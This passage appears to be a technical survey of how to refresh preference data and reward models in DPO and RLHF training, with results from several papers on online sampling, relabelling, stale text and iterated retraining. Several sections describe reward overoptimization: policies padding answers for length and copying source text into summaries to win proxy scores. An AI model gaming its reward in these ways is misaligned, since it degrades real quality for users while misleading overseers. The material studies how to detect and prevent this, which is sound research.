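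Sampling new responses from the policy adds little if they are used only as the rejected responses. At the start of training, or when β is small, DPO gives every pair a weight close to one half. The gradient of log π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities add up to one. With nearly equal weights, the gradient terms for the rejected responses therefore mostly cancel, which leaves something close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In the experiments, this kind of online DPO scored 37.6% on the UltraFeedback prompts, and plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses scored 35.8%.

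Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found much less need for excellent chosen responses. They trained the same Tülu model on pairs in which Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one, and no judge checked which was better. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o. The two datasets differ in both text and labeller, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Across many pairs of Qwen models, improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, and then made little difference.

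The two studies may disagree partly because they emphasise different measures. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen responses had a large effect on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whole responses, but a much smaller effect on knowledge and mathematics scores. Geng and colleagues averaged mostly over tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Geng and colleagues also relabelled their best dataset with GPT-4o, keeping the text unchanged. The original labels always preferred the larger model's response. GPT-4o's labels matched them on 80.5% of the pairs, so relabelling reversed nearly a fifth. The average score was 62.9 with the new labels, slightly below the 63.4 with the original ones. Even a strong judge may therefore improve little on labels that are already right often enough.

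A small amount of fresh text can still improve good stored data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* sampled eight responses from the starting model for 10% or 20% of the prompts and kept the best one. It then paired that response with the stored chosen response and used the reward model to label which was better.

| Stored data | No fresh text | 10% of prompts | 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality chosen responses | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
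| Lower-quality chosen responses | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

With good stored data, refreshing a tenth of the prompts added almost five points on AlpacaEval, and refreshing a fifth added no more. With the weaker data, the gain was small and may be overstated, because the 25.8% baseline matches the result for a slightly worse dataset, and the dataset with the same chosen responses scored 26.7%. The labeller was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the new text.

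### How fresh the text has to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how old the training text was. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated responses while another trained on them with DPO, and the researchers copied the trained weights to the generating copy every s updates. With s = 1, the text is always current. Without any copying, the starting model generates all the text, but the labels come from the same source as in the other runs.

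The labeller was fixed within each task. A program labelled the mathematics responses by comparing each answer with the known solution, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B labelled the chat responses. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks in the table.

| Updates between copies | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
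| No copying | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4% |

On mathematics, text up to 100 updates old was as useful as current text. Text from the starting model alone produced a little over half of the online gain on MATH-500. That run also kept its reference model fixed, while the others updated theirs along with the model generating the text. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from the other policies' freedom to move further from the starting point, rather than from the text.

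Chat training needed newer text. Without copying, the policy gained only about a quarter as much on AlpacaEval as it did with online training. The reference model was fixed in all of these runs. Copying every five or ten updates gave results close to fully online training, except for the 43.0% on Arena-Hard. Scores from the older GPT-4 judge showed no comparable drop on either benchmark.

Mathematics may have tolerated older text for reasons other than its checkable answers. The mathematics runs used a β of 0.1, while the chat runs used 0.01, and the lower value lets the policy move much further from the reference model. The chat runs also had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates would have gone through all of them about three times before the writer was updated. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the instability as a problem with their chat settings, and other settings might allow the writer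 to be updated less often. Even so, the results on both tasks support the finding of Tang and colleagues that a little shuffling does no harm.

How old the text can be also depends on the training algorithm. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, lost accuracy on reasoning tasks when its text was 16 updates old and collapsed at 32. A corrected version averaged 53.7% with text 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% for training on current text. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to the weights that these methods use to correct for old text, because a few responses can receive very large weights and dominate an update. Their correction kept training stable with text 128 updates old. DPO uses no such weights, which may help explain why it needed no special correction with text 100 updates old.

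Older text can have a drawback that final scores don't show. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing a larger lag slowed Qwen3-8B's early progress in reinforcement learning.

### What scoring and sampling cost

Relabelling requires the reward model to read two responses, while sampling requires the policy to write several and the reward model to read them all. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on, which allows a rough estimate of the compute involved.

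Suppose that the policy and the reward model both have 8 billion parameters, the prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 500. The cost per pair, in trillions of operations, is then:

| Step | Stored, original labels | Stored, relabelled | Five fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write responses | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Score responses | 0 | 22 | 56 |
| DPO update, including the reference model | 90 | 90 | 90 |
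| Total | 90 | 112 | 189 |

Relabelling adds a quarter to the compute needed for ordinary DPO, while sampling five responses more than doubles it. The compute required depends heavily on the reward model's size. With a 0.4-billion-parameter model such as PairRM, relabelling takes about 1 trillion operations and sampling about 46 trillion. A developer can also reuse the new labels in every later epoch and for other policies, but has to sample again whenever the text needs refreshing.

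Counting operations understates how long sampling takes. A reward model can process all 500 tokens of a response in parallel, but the policy has to generate them one at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, online training took 1.7 times as long as training on softly relabelled pairs.

Copying the weights less often lets the generating model produce many responses in parallel while training continues, though it doesn't reduce the number of responses. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this overlap can use hardware much more efficiently when generation is slower than training. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for inference in their single-task runs.

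### Choosing between relabelling and sampling

Someone with a stored dataset and a good reward model can start with the 2,000-prompt comparison, which *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* estimates takes about 3% of the resources of a training epoch. If the stored responses usually win, relabelling them is a reasonable way to save resources, at least for one round. After that round, Zephyr gained about four times as much from fresh text as from training on the same pairs again, which was enough to justify sampling.

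None of these runs kept UltraFeedback's original labels, so they are better evidence for using the stored text than for replacing its labels. It makes sense to check a sample of the pairs where the original labels and the reward model disagree before relabelling everything. If the two are right about equally often, ordinary DPO with the original labels takes less compute and may work as well.

Sampling from the policy is worthwhile from the start if its responses usually beat the stored ones. Llama 3 gained about three times as much from its first round on fresh responses as from relabelled pairs, and a second round on the relabelled pairs added almost nothing. Many current chat models probably write better responses than the models used to build UltraFeedback in 2023, so their responses are now likely to beat those in old public datasets more often.

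Partial sampling is a good compromise when the stored responses are strong. Under the same assumptions as before, writing and scoring eight responses for a tenth of the prompts takes about 16 trillion operations per pair, averaged over the whole dataset, compared with 22 trillion to score every stored pair.

The case for sampling is stronger for tasks with checkable answers. The checker can label new answers as reliably as old ones, and the policy can generate them in large batches. Relabelling is also less useful for these tasks, because a checker can rank a stored pair only if one answer is right and the other is wrong.

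## Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

A frozen reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, even though its score for any given response stays the same. This happens because the policy starts producing kinds of responses that the reward model wasn't trained to score. Relabelling mostly avoids this problem because the stored responses resemble those in the reward model's training data. Online training doesn't avoid it, so developers may have to pay for new judgements as well as new responses.

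### How a labeller goes out of date

Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs of answers that are 50 to 150 words long, and people usually preferred the longer answer because it was more complete. The model might learn to add 0.01 to the score for every extra word, which works well on the stored pairs but also rewards the policy for writing longer answers. Once the policy's answers reach 300 or 400 words, people may find them padded, yet the reward model still scores a 400-word answer one point above a 300-word answer and gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The stored pairs can't reveal this error because none of them contains an answer that long.

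Tang and colleagues measured the proxy's accuracy during online training by checking how often it chose the same response as the gold model in pairs the policy wrote around each training step. Accuracy fell as the policy's responses moved away from the original dataset, which they consider a partial explanation for overoptimization. They measured one run with standard settings on each dataset, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

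In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) found a steeper fall in accuracy on artificial tasks where a formula gives the true reward. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and used it to label pairs that the policy wrote during DPO training. On two of the four tasks, using words from a list and working through arithmetic expressions, the reward model's accuracy fell to about 50% at some points, no better than guessing.

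The online runs still beat offline DPO on the same 50,000 comparisons. The table gives the final true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO with the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 12 | 33.2 |
| Use words from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Write text that a large model finds likelier than a small one does | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Work through arithmetic expressions | −17.1 | −3.5 |

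A reward model can therefore be useful even if it doesn't stay accurate for the whole run, probably because the policy learns a lot before the labels get worse.

### When falling accuracy becomes overoptimization

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a formula that links the proxy's errors to changes in true quality. Let A(y) be the amount by which a response's proxy score exceeds the average for its prompt. Reinforcement learning makes responses with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If each probability changes in proportion to itself and to A(y), the average true reward changes by approximately

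η × average of [ A(y) · r*(x, y) ]

where η is the size of the step, r* is the true reward, and the average covers the policy's current responses. Because A averages to zero, this is η times the covariance between the proxy score and the true reward.

If four equally likely responses have A values of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and an expert scores them 70, 60, 50 and 40, the average product of A value and score is 17.5, and the update improves the policy. If the response with the highest proxy score later in training is a padded one, and the expert's scores are 40, 60, 60 and 50, the average product is −5. The same kind of update then makes the policy worse, even though its proxy score keeps rising. Overoptimization starts when the covariance on the policy's current text turns negative. Accuracy on the stored pairs can remain high because the formula doesn't involve them.

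Ye and Benton found that in practice the formula nearly always predicted improvement, even when the expert's scores were falling. They suggest that failures such as rambling or incoherence can cause sudden drops that an estimate based on small steps misses. Measuring the agreement between proxy and expert cleanly also took roughly a thousand expert-scored responses, so monitoring uses up part of the labelling budget.

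### What each kind of refresh adds

People use "refreshing the labels" for three different procedures:

| Procedure | Effect on stored pairs | Effect on fresh pairs | New outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same reward model again | None | Labels them, with the same errors as before | None |
| Retrain the reward model on its own labels | Changes some labels | Can reduce errors or reinforce them | None |
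| Retrain it on new human or expert judgements of fresh text | May change some labels | Corrects errors that the judgements reveal | Yes |

Self-training can still improve a reward model by making better use of the original human labels, as Iterative Data Smoothing tries to do. But it can't correct a mistake about text that no person has judged. In the length example, the reward model would mark the 400-word answer as chosen and then train on that label, which would strengthen the error.

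Singhal and colleagues tested a version of this in which the policy used its implicit reward to label its own responses, then trained on those labels and some true ones. Training failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and gave poor results on the word-list task, although this version did best of all on the remaining task. A separate labeller trained only on true labels was more reliable, whether it was an ordinary reward model or a second model trained with DPO. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training on its own noisy labels made the policy worse at labelling.

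### Retraining during the run in 2019

OpenAI researchers were already updating reward models with new human judgements in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. For each judgement, a person picked the best of four responses.

In their online runs, people kept judging responses from the current policy. The researchers trained the reward model once at the start and retrained it 19 times during the run. Each time, they started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. They collected three quarters of the additional labels in the first half of training.

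In the runs they called offline, people judged only the original model's responses, and the reward model then stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning still used newly generated text, so both kinds of run count as online in the sense used here. The comparison therefore measures the value of updating the reward model.

| Task | Labels in each run | Preferred the refreshed run | Preferred the fixed run |
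|---|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Refreshing the reward model made no clear difference on the style tasks, possibly because they needed very little preference data. It helped with summaries, but those results are noisy. On Reddit, labellers preferred the refreshed run to the fixed one on 64% of posts (the paper's introduction says 71%), but they also preferred a refreshed run with 30,000 labels to one with 60,000 on 60% of posts.

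New judgements can also introduce new errors. The refreshed policies copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries, and 98% in their news summaries, directly from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, probably in part because checking for copying is a quick way to check accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say that continuous labelling made quality control harder, so they failed to catch the problem. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, training the reward model on each batch and then freezing it while the policy trains, before collecting the next. This gives developers time to check the labels before training on them.

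### Spending a small labelling budget

If a developer can afford a few thousand new judgements, one option is to train the policy on them directly. Another is to train the reward model on them as well and let it label many more pairs. Singhal and colleagues compared the two. Their method, D2PO, alternates between these steps:

1. The policy writes pairs, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on them with DPO.
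2. At intervals, the true reward labels a small selection of the recent pairs.
3. The reward model trains on the new true labels, and so does the policy.

Each run started with 1,600 true labels and added 1,000 to 4,000 more, depending on the task. For every added label, the reward model produced 16 to 32 of its own. It never trained on these, so its errors didn't affect its later training. Its accuracy on the policy's current text stayed above chance and sometimes improved, even though it was trained on far fewer true labels than the frozen model, which had 50,000.

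With the same number of true labels, D2PO reached a higher reward than direct training on two tasks and got to the maximum sooner on the noun task. In one case, it reached a score of about 35 with about 100 added labels, while direct training needed about 300. The paper attributes this result to the word-list task, but that task's maximum score is 30, so the result is probably from the noun task. On arithmetic, D2PO did not clearly need fewer labels.

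The evidence from ordinary chat is weaker. With 500 added judgements from GPT-4, at a cost of $60 a run, D2PO achieved a higher reward than the other methods and raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 7.3% to 8.3%. But when a public reward model called Eurus supplied the true labels, the win rate fell to 6.3%, while the baseline without an updated reward model reached 10.4%. Even with an updated reward model, a policy can improve by the labeller's standard while getting worse by another.

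The choice of which fresh pairs to label made little difference. Singhal and colleagues usually sent the pairs with the closest scores for labelling, but random pairs worked about as well. Ye and Benton likewise found no benefit from choosing responses on which the proxy was inconsistent or disagreed most with the expert.

Changing how the policy generates the pairs may help more. In *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), half of the pairs are ordinary samples from the policy. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates the changes from training so far, and the other from a version that partly undoes them. Feng and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in the second round of iterative DPO, with a reward model labelling the pairs instead of people. The method matched the other methods' final reward with about 40% fewer labels, but generating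 each pair took roughly 1.5 times as much computation.

### What to carry over between rounds

Training in repeated rounds requires deciding what to keep from earlier rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this choice over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers, a policy with 410 million, and a main proxy reward model with 70 million. In each round, the current policy responded to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled pairs of responses, and a new proxy learned from the labels. The policy then trained against that proxy by reinforcement learning with a very small KL penalty.

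The proxy's scores moved closer to the gold scores with each round, and the policy improved. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. After the fourth, the proxy and gold scores still diverged when the policy moved far enough from its starting point, so some overoptimization remained.

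Training each new proxy on the pairs from every round so far worked best. Training on only the latest pairs gave worse results, as did training on a sample of the same size drawn from all the rounds. By the fourth round, pooling all the pairs gave the proxy four times as many as either alternative. A mixture of old and new pairs did only slightly better than the same number of new ones, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the larger dataset.

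Combining old reward models worked less well than keeping their data. Averaging the models' scores or weights did about as well as using only the newest model. With proxy reward models of 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score across all rounds came close to pooling the preference pairs, but it requires running every old reward model during policy training.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round and training it against the newest proxy reward model was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the damage from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting discards what the policy learned, but the reward model keeps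 the information from all the judgements.

### A labeller trained only on stored pairs

A reward model can work well on stored text and still be unsuitable for online training. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small reward models on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and used them to label the other 70%. DPO on these labels worked about as well as DPO on the human labels for the same pairs. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a gold model preferred the trained policy's responses to those of its SFT model 66.7% of the time with the reward model's labels and 65.7% with human labels, on average over the Anthropic datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 60.8% and 60.4%.

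Giving more weight to pairs on which the labeller was confident improved the results. This method, CW-DPO, uses the factor from geometric averaging, 2q − 1, but applies it to each pair's whole loss.

They then used a labeller of the same kind, with 0.5 billion parameters, to label fresh responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's responses to those of its SFT model.

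| Dataset | Fresh text, labeller trained on stored pairs | Fresh text, separate reward model | Stored text, labeller trained on stored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 85.3% | 61.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 46.2% | 66.9% | 56.6% |

On the summaries, online training with the small labeller left the policy worse than the SFT model. The figures for stored text may be wrong, since they match the paper's main results for a different model, OPT-13B. The main results for the 3-billion-parameter policy are 73.3% and 62.7%, which would make the disadvantage of fresh text even larger.

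Afzali and colleagues blame the mismatch between the fresh responses and the labeller's training data. A plot of the text's internal representations shows the fresh responses in a separate region, but they didn't measure the labeller's accuracy on fresh text. The separate reward model also had about half a billion parameters, so size doesn't explain its better results, but better training data might. Labellers of this size matched only 63% of the human choices on stored HH-RLHF pairs, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

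In contrast, Tang and colleagues' online policies did better than their offline ones, perhaps because their proxy was stronger, having learned from consistent gold labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, relabelled stored text again beat fresh text. If a reward model is only slightly better than chance on the dataset it was trained on, relabelling that dataset is safer than using the model to train on new text.

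### Expert feedback at intervals

Ye and Benton studied how many new judgements are needed to keep a reward model useful. A policy based on Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research. They used stronger models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans, giving each response a written critique and a score out of 100. The proxy reward model started as a copy of the policy's original model.

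They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. These gains define the performance gap. For example, a method that used fewer judgements and raised the score for stories by 19.5 points would recover 50% of the gap.

| Policy | How the proxy learned from the expert | Gap recovered | Expert judgements compared with direct training |
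|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training; the expert's judgements only decided when to stop | 8% | Not given |
| Qwen3-8B | Repeatedly revised grading instructions | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B | Repeated fine-tuning, smaller batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B | Repeated fine-tuning, larger batches | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No training; the expert's judgements only decided when to stop | 39% | Not given |
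| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Repeatedly revised grading instructions | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Repeated fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Revising the instructions used the fewest judgements, but revisions after the first brought little improvement. Fine-tuning worked much better once there was enough data. For Qwen, the fine-tuning schedule that used the fewest judgements trained the proxy on 3,000 at the start and another 1,500 after every 500 steps of policy training. With a much smaller first batch, the proxy agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning.

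A proxy that learned only from the expert's written critiques did as well as one that learned from both the critiques and the numerical scores. When the proxy learned only from the scores, the policy overoptimized it within 200 steps of each refresh, even with as much data as the larger batches. A conventional reward model, which learns from choices or scores alone, may therefore need refreshing more often than these results suggest.

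To separate the quality of the proxy from the policy's training history, Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch against each of the Qwen proxies from successive rounds. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had been trained only on the original policy's responses, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the start of training. The later ones agreed with it more only after several hundred steps, when the policy was writing text closer to what they had been trained on.

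Unlike Wolf and colleagues, they got good results in their main runs by continuing from the current policy. They also found overoptimization difficult to reverse, so the results may differ because they refreshed their fine-tuned proxies before much damage had occurred. These results come from one or two runs per method and two tasks. Judgements from different human experts would also be less consistent than those from a single model, so more of them might be needed.

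### Whether to relabel the old pairs

An updated reward model could also relabel the pairs from earlier rounds. Whether to do so depends on where the old labels came from and how the pairs will be used.

When a developer trains the next reward model on pairs that people labelled, the original labels are usually worth keeping. They provide information from outside the reward model, and replacing all of them with its predictions would make the update self-training. Ziegler and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both reused old pairs with their original labels.

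Relabelling pairs that will train a policy makes sense when the updated reward model's labels for the old text are more accurate than the existing ones. Updating the model on new judgements of fresh text doesn't guarantee this. The later proxies in Ye and Benton's experiment were no better than the first at judging text close to the original policy's, which suggests that they would have labelled first-round pairs about as accurately as the first did. An update should help more if the new judgements correct a mistake that affects both old and new responses, such as a preference for length.

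Relabelling is easier to justify for pairs that an earlier reward model labelled during online training. Those labels contain no direct human judgement, and if a developer saves the pairs for reuse, labels from several versions of the reward model can contradict one another. Rescoring stored experience helped PEBBLE's robots, but that result doesn't show how much it would help a language model.

None of the language-model experiments in this section compared old labels with updated ones on the same stored pairs. As a first check, a developer can hold back some human-labelled pairs from the earliest round and measure the accuracy of the old and new reward models on them. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the sampling error is about 2 points, so the check would detect only a fairly large improvement. A fuller test would be to train two policies on the same old text, one with labels from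 the first reward model and one with labels from the last.
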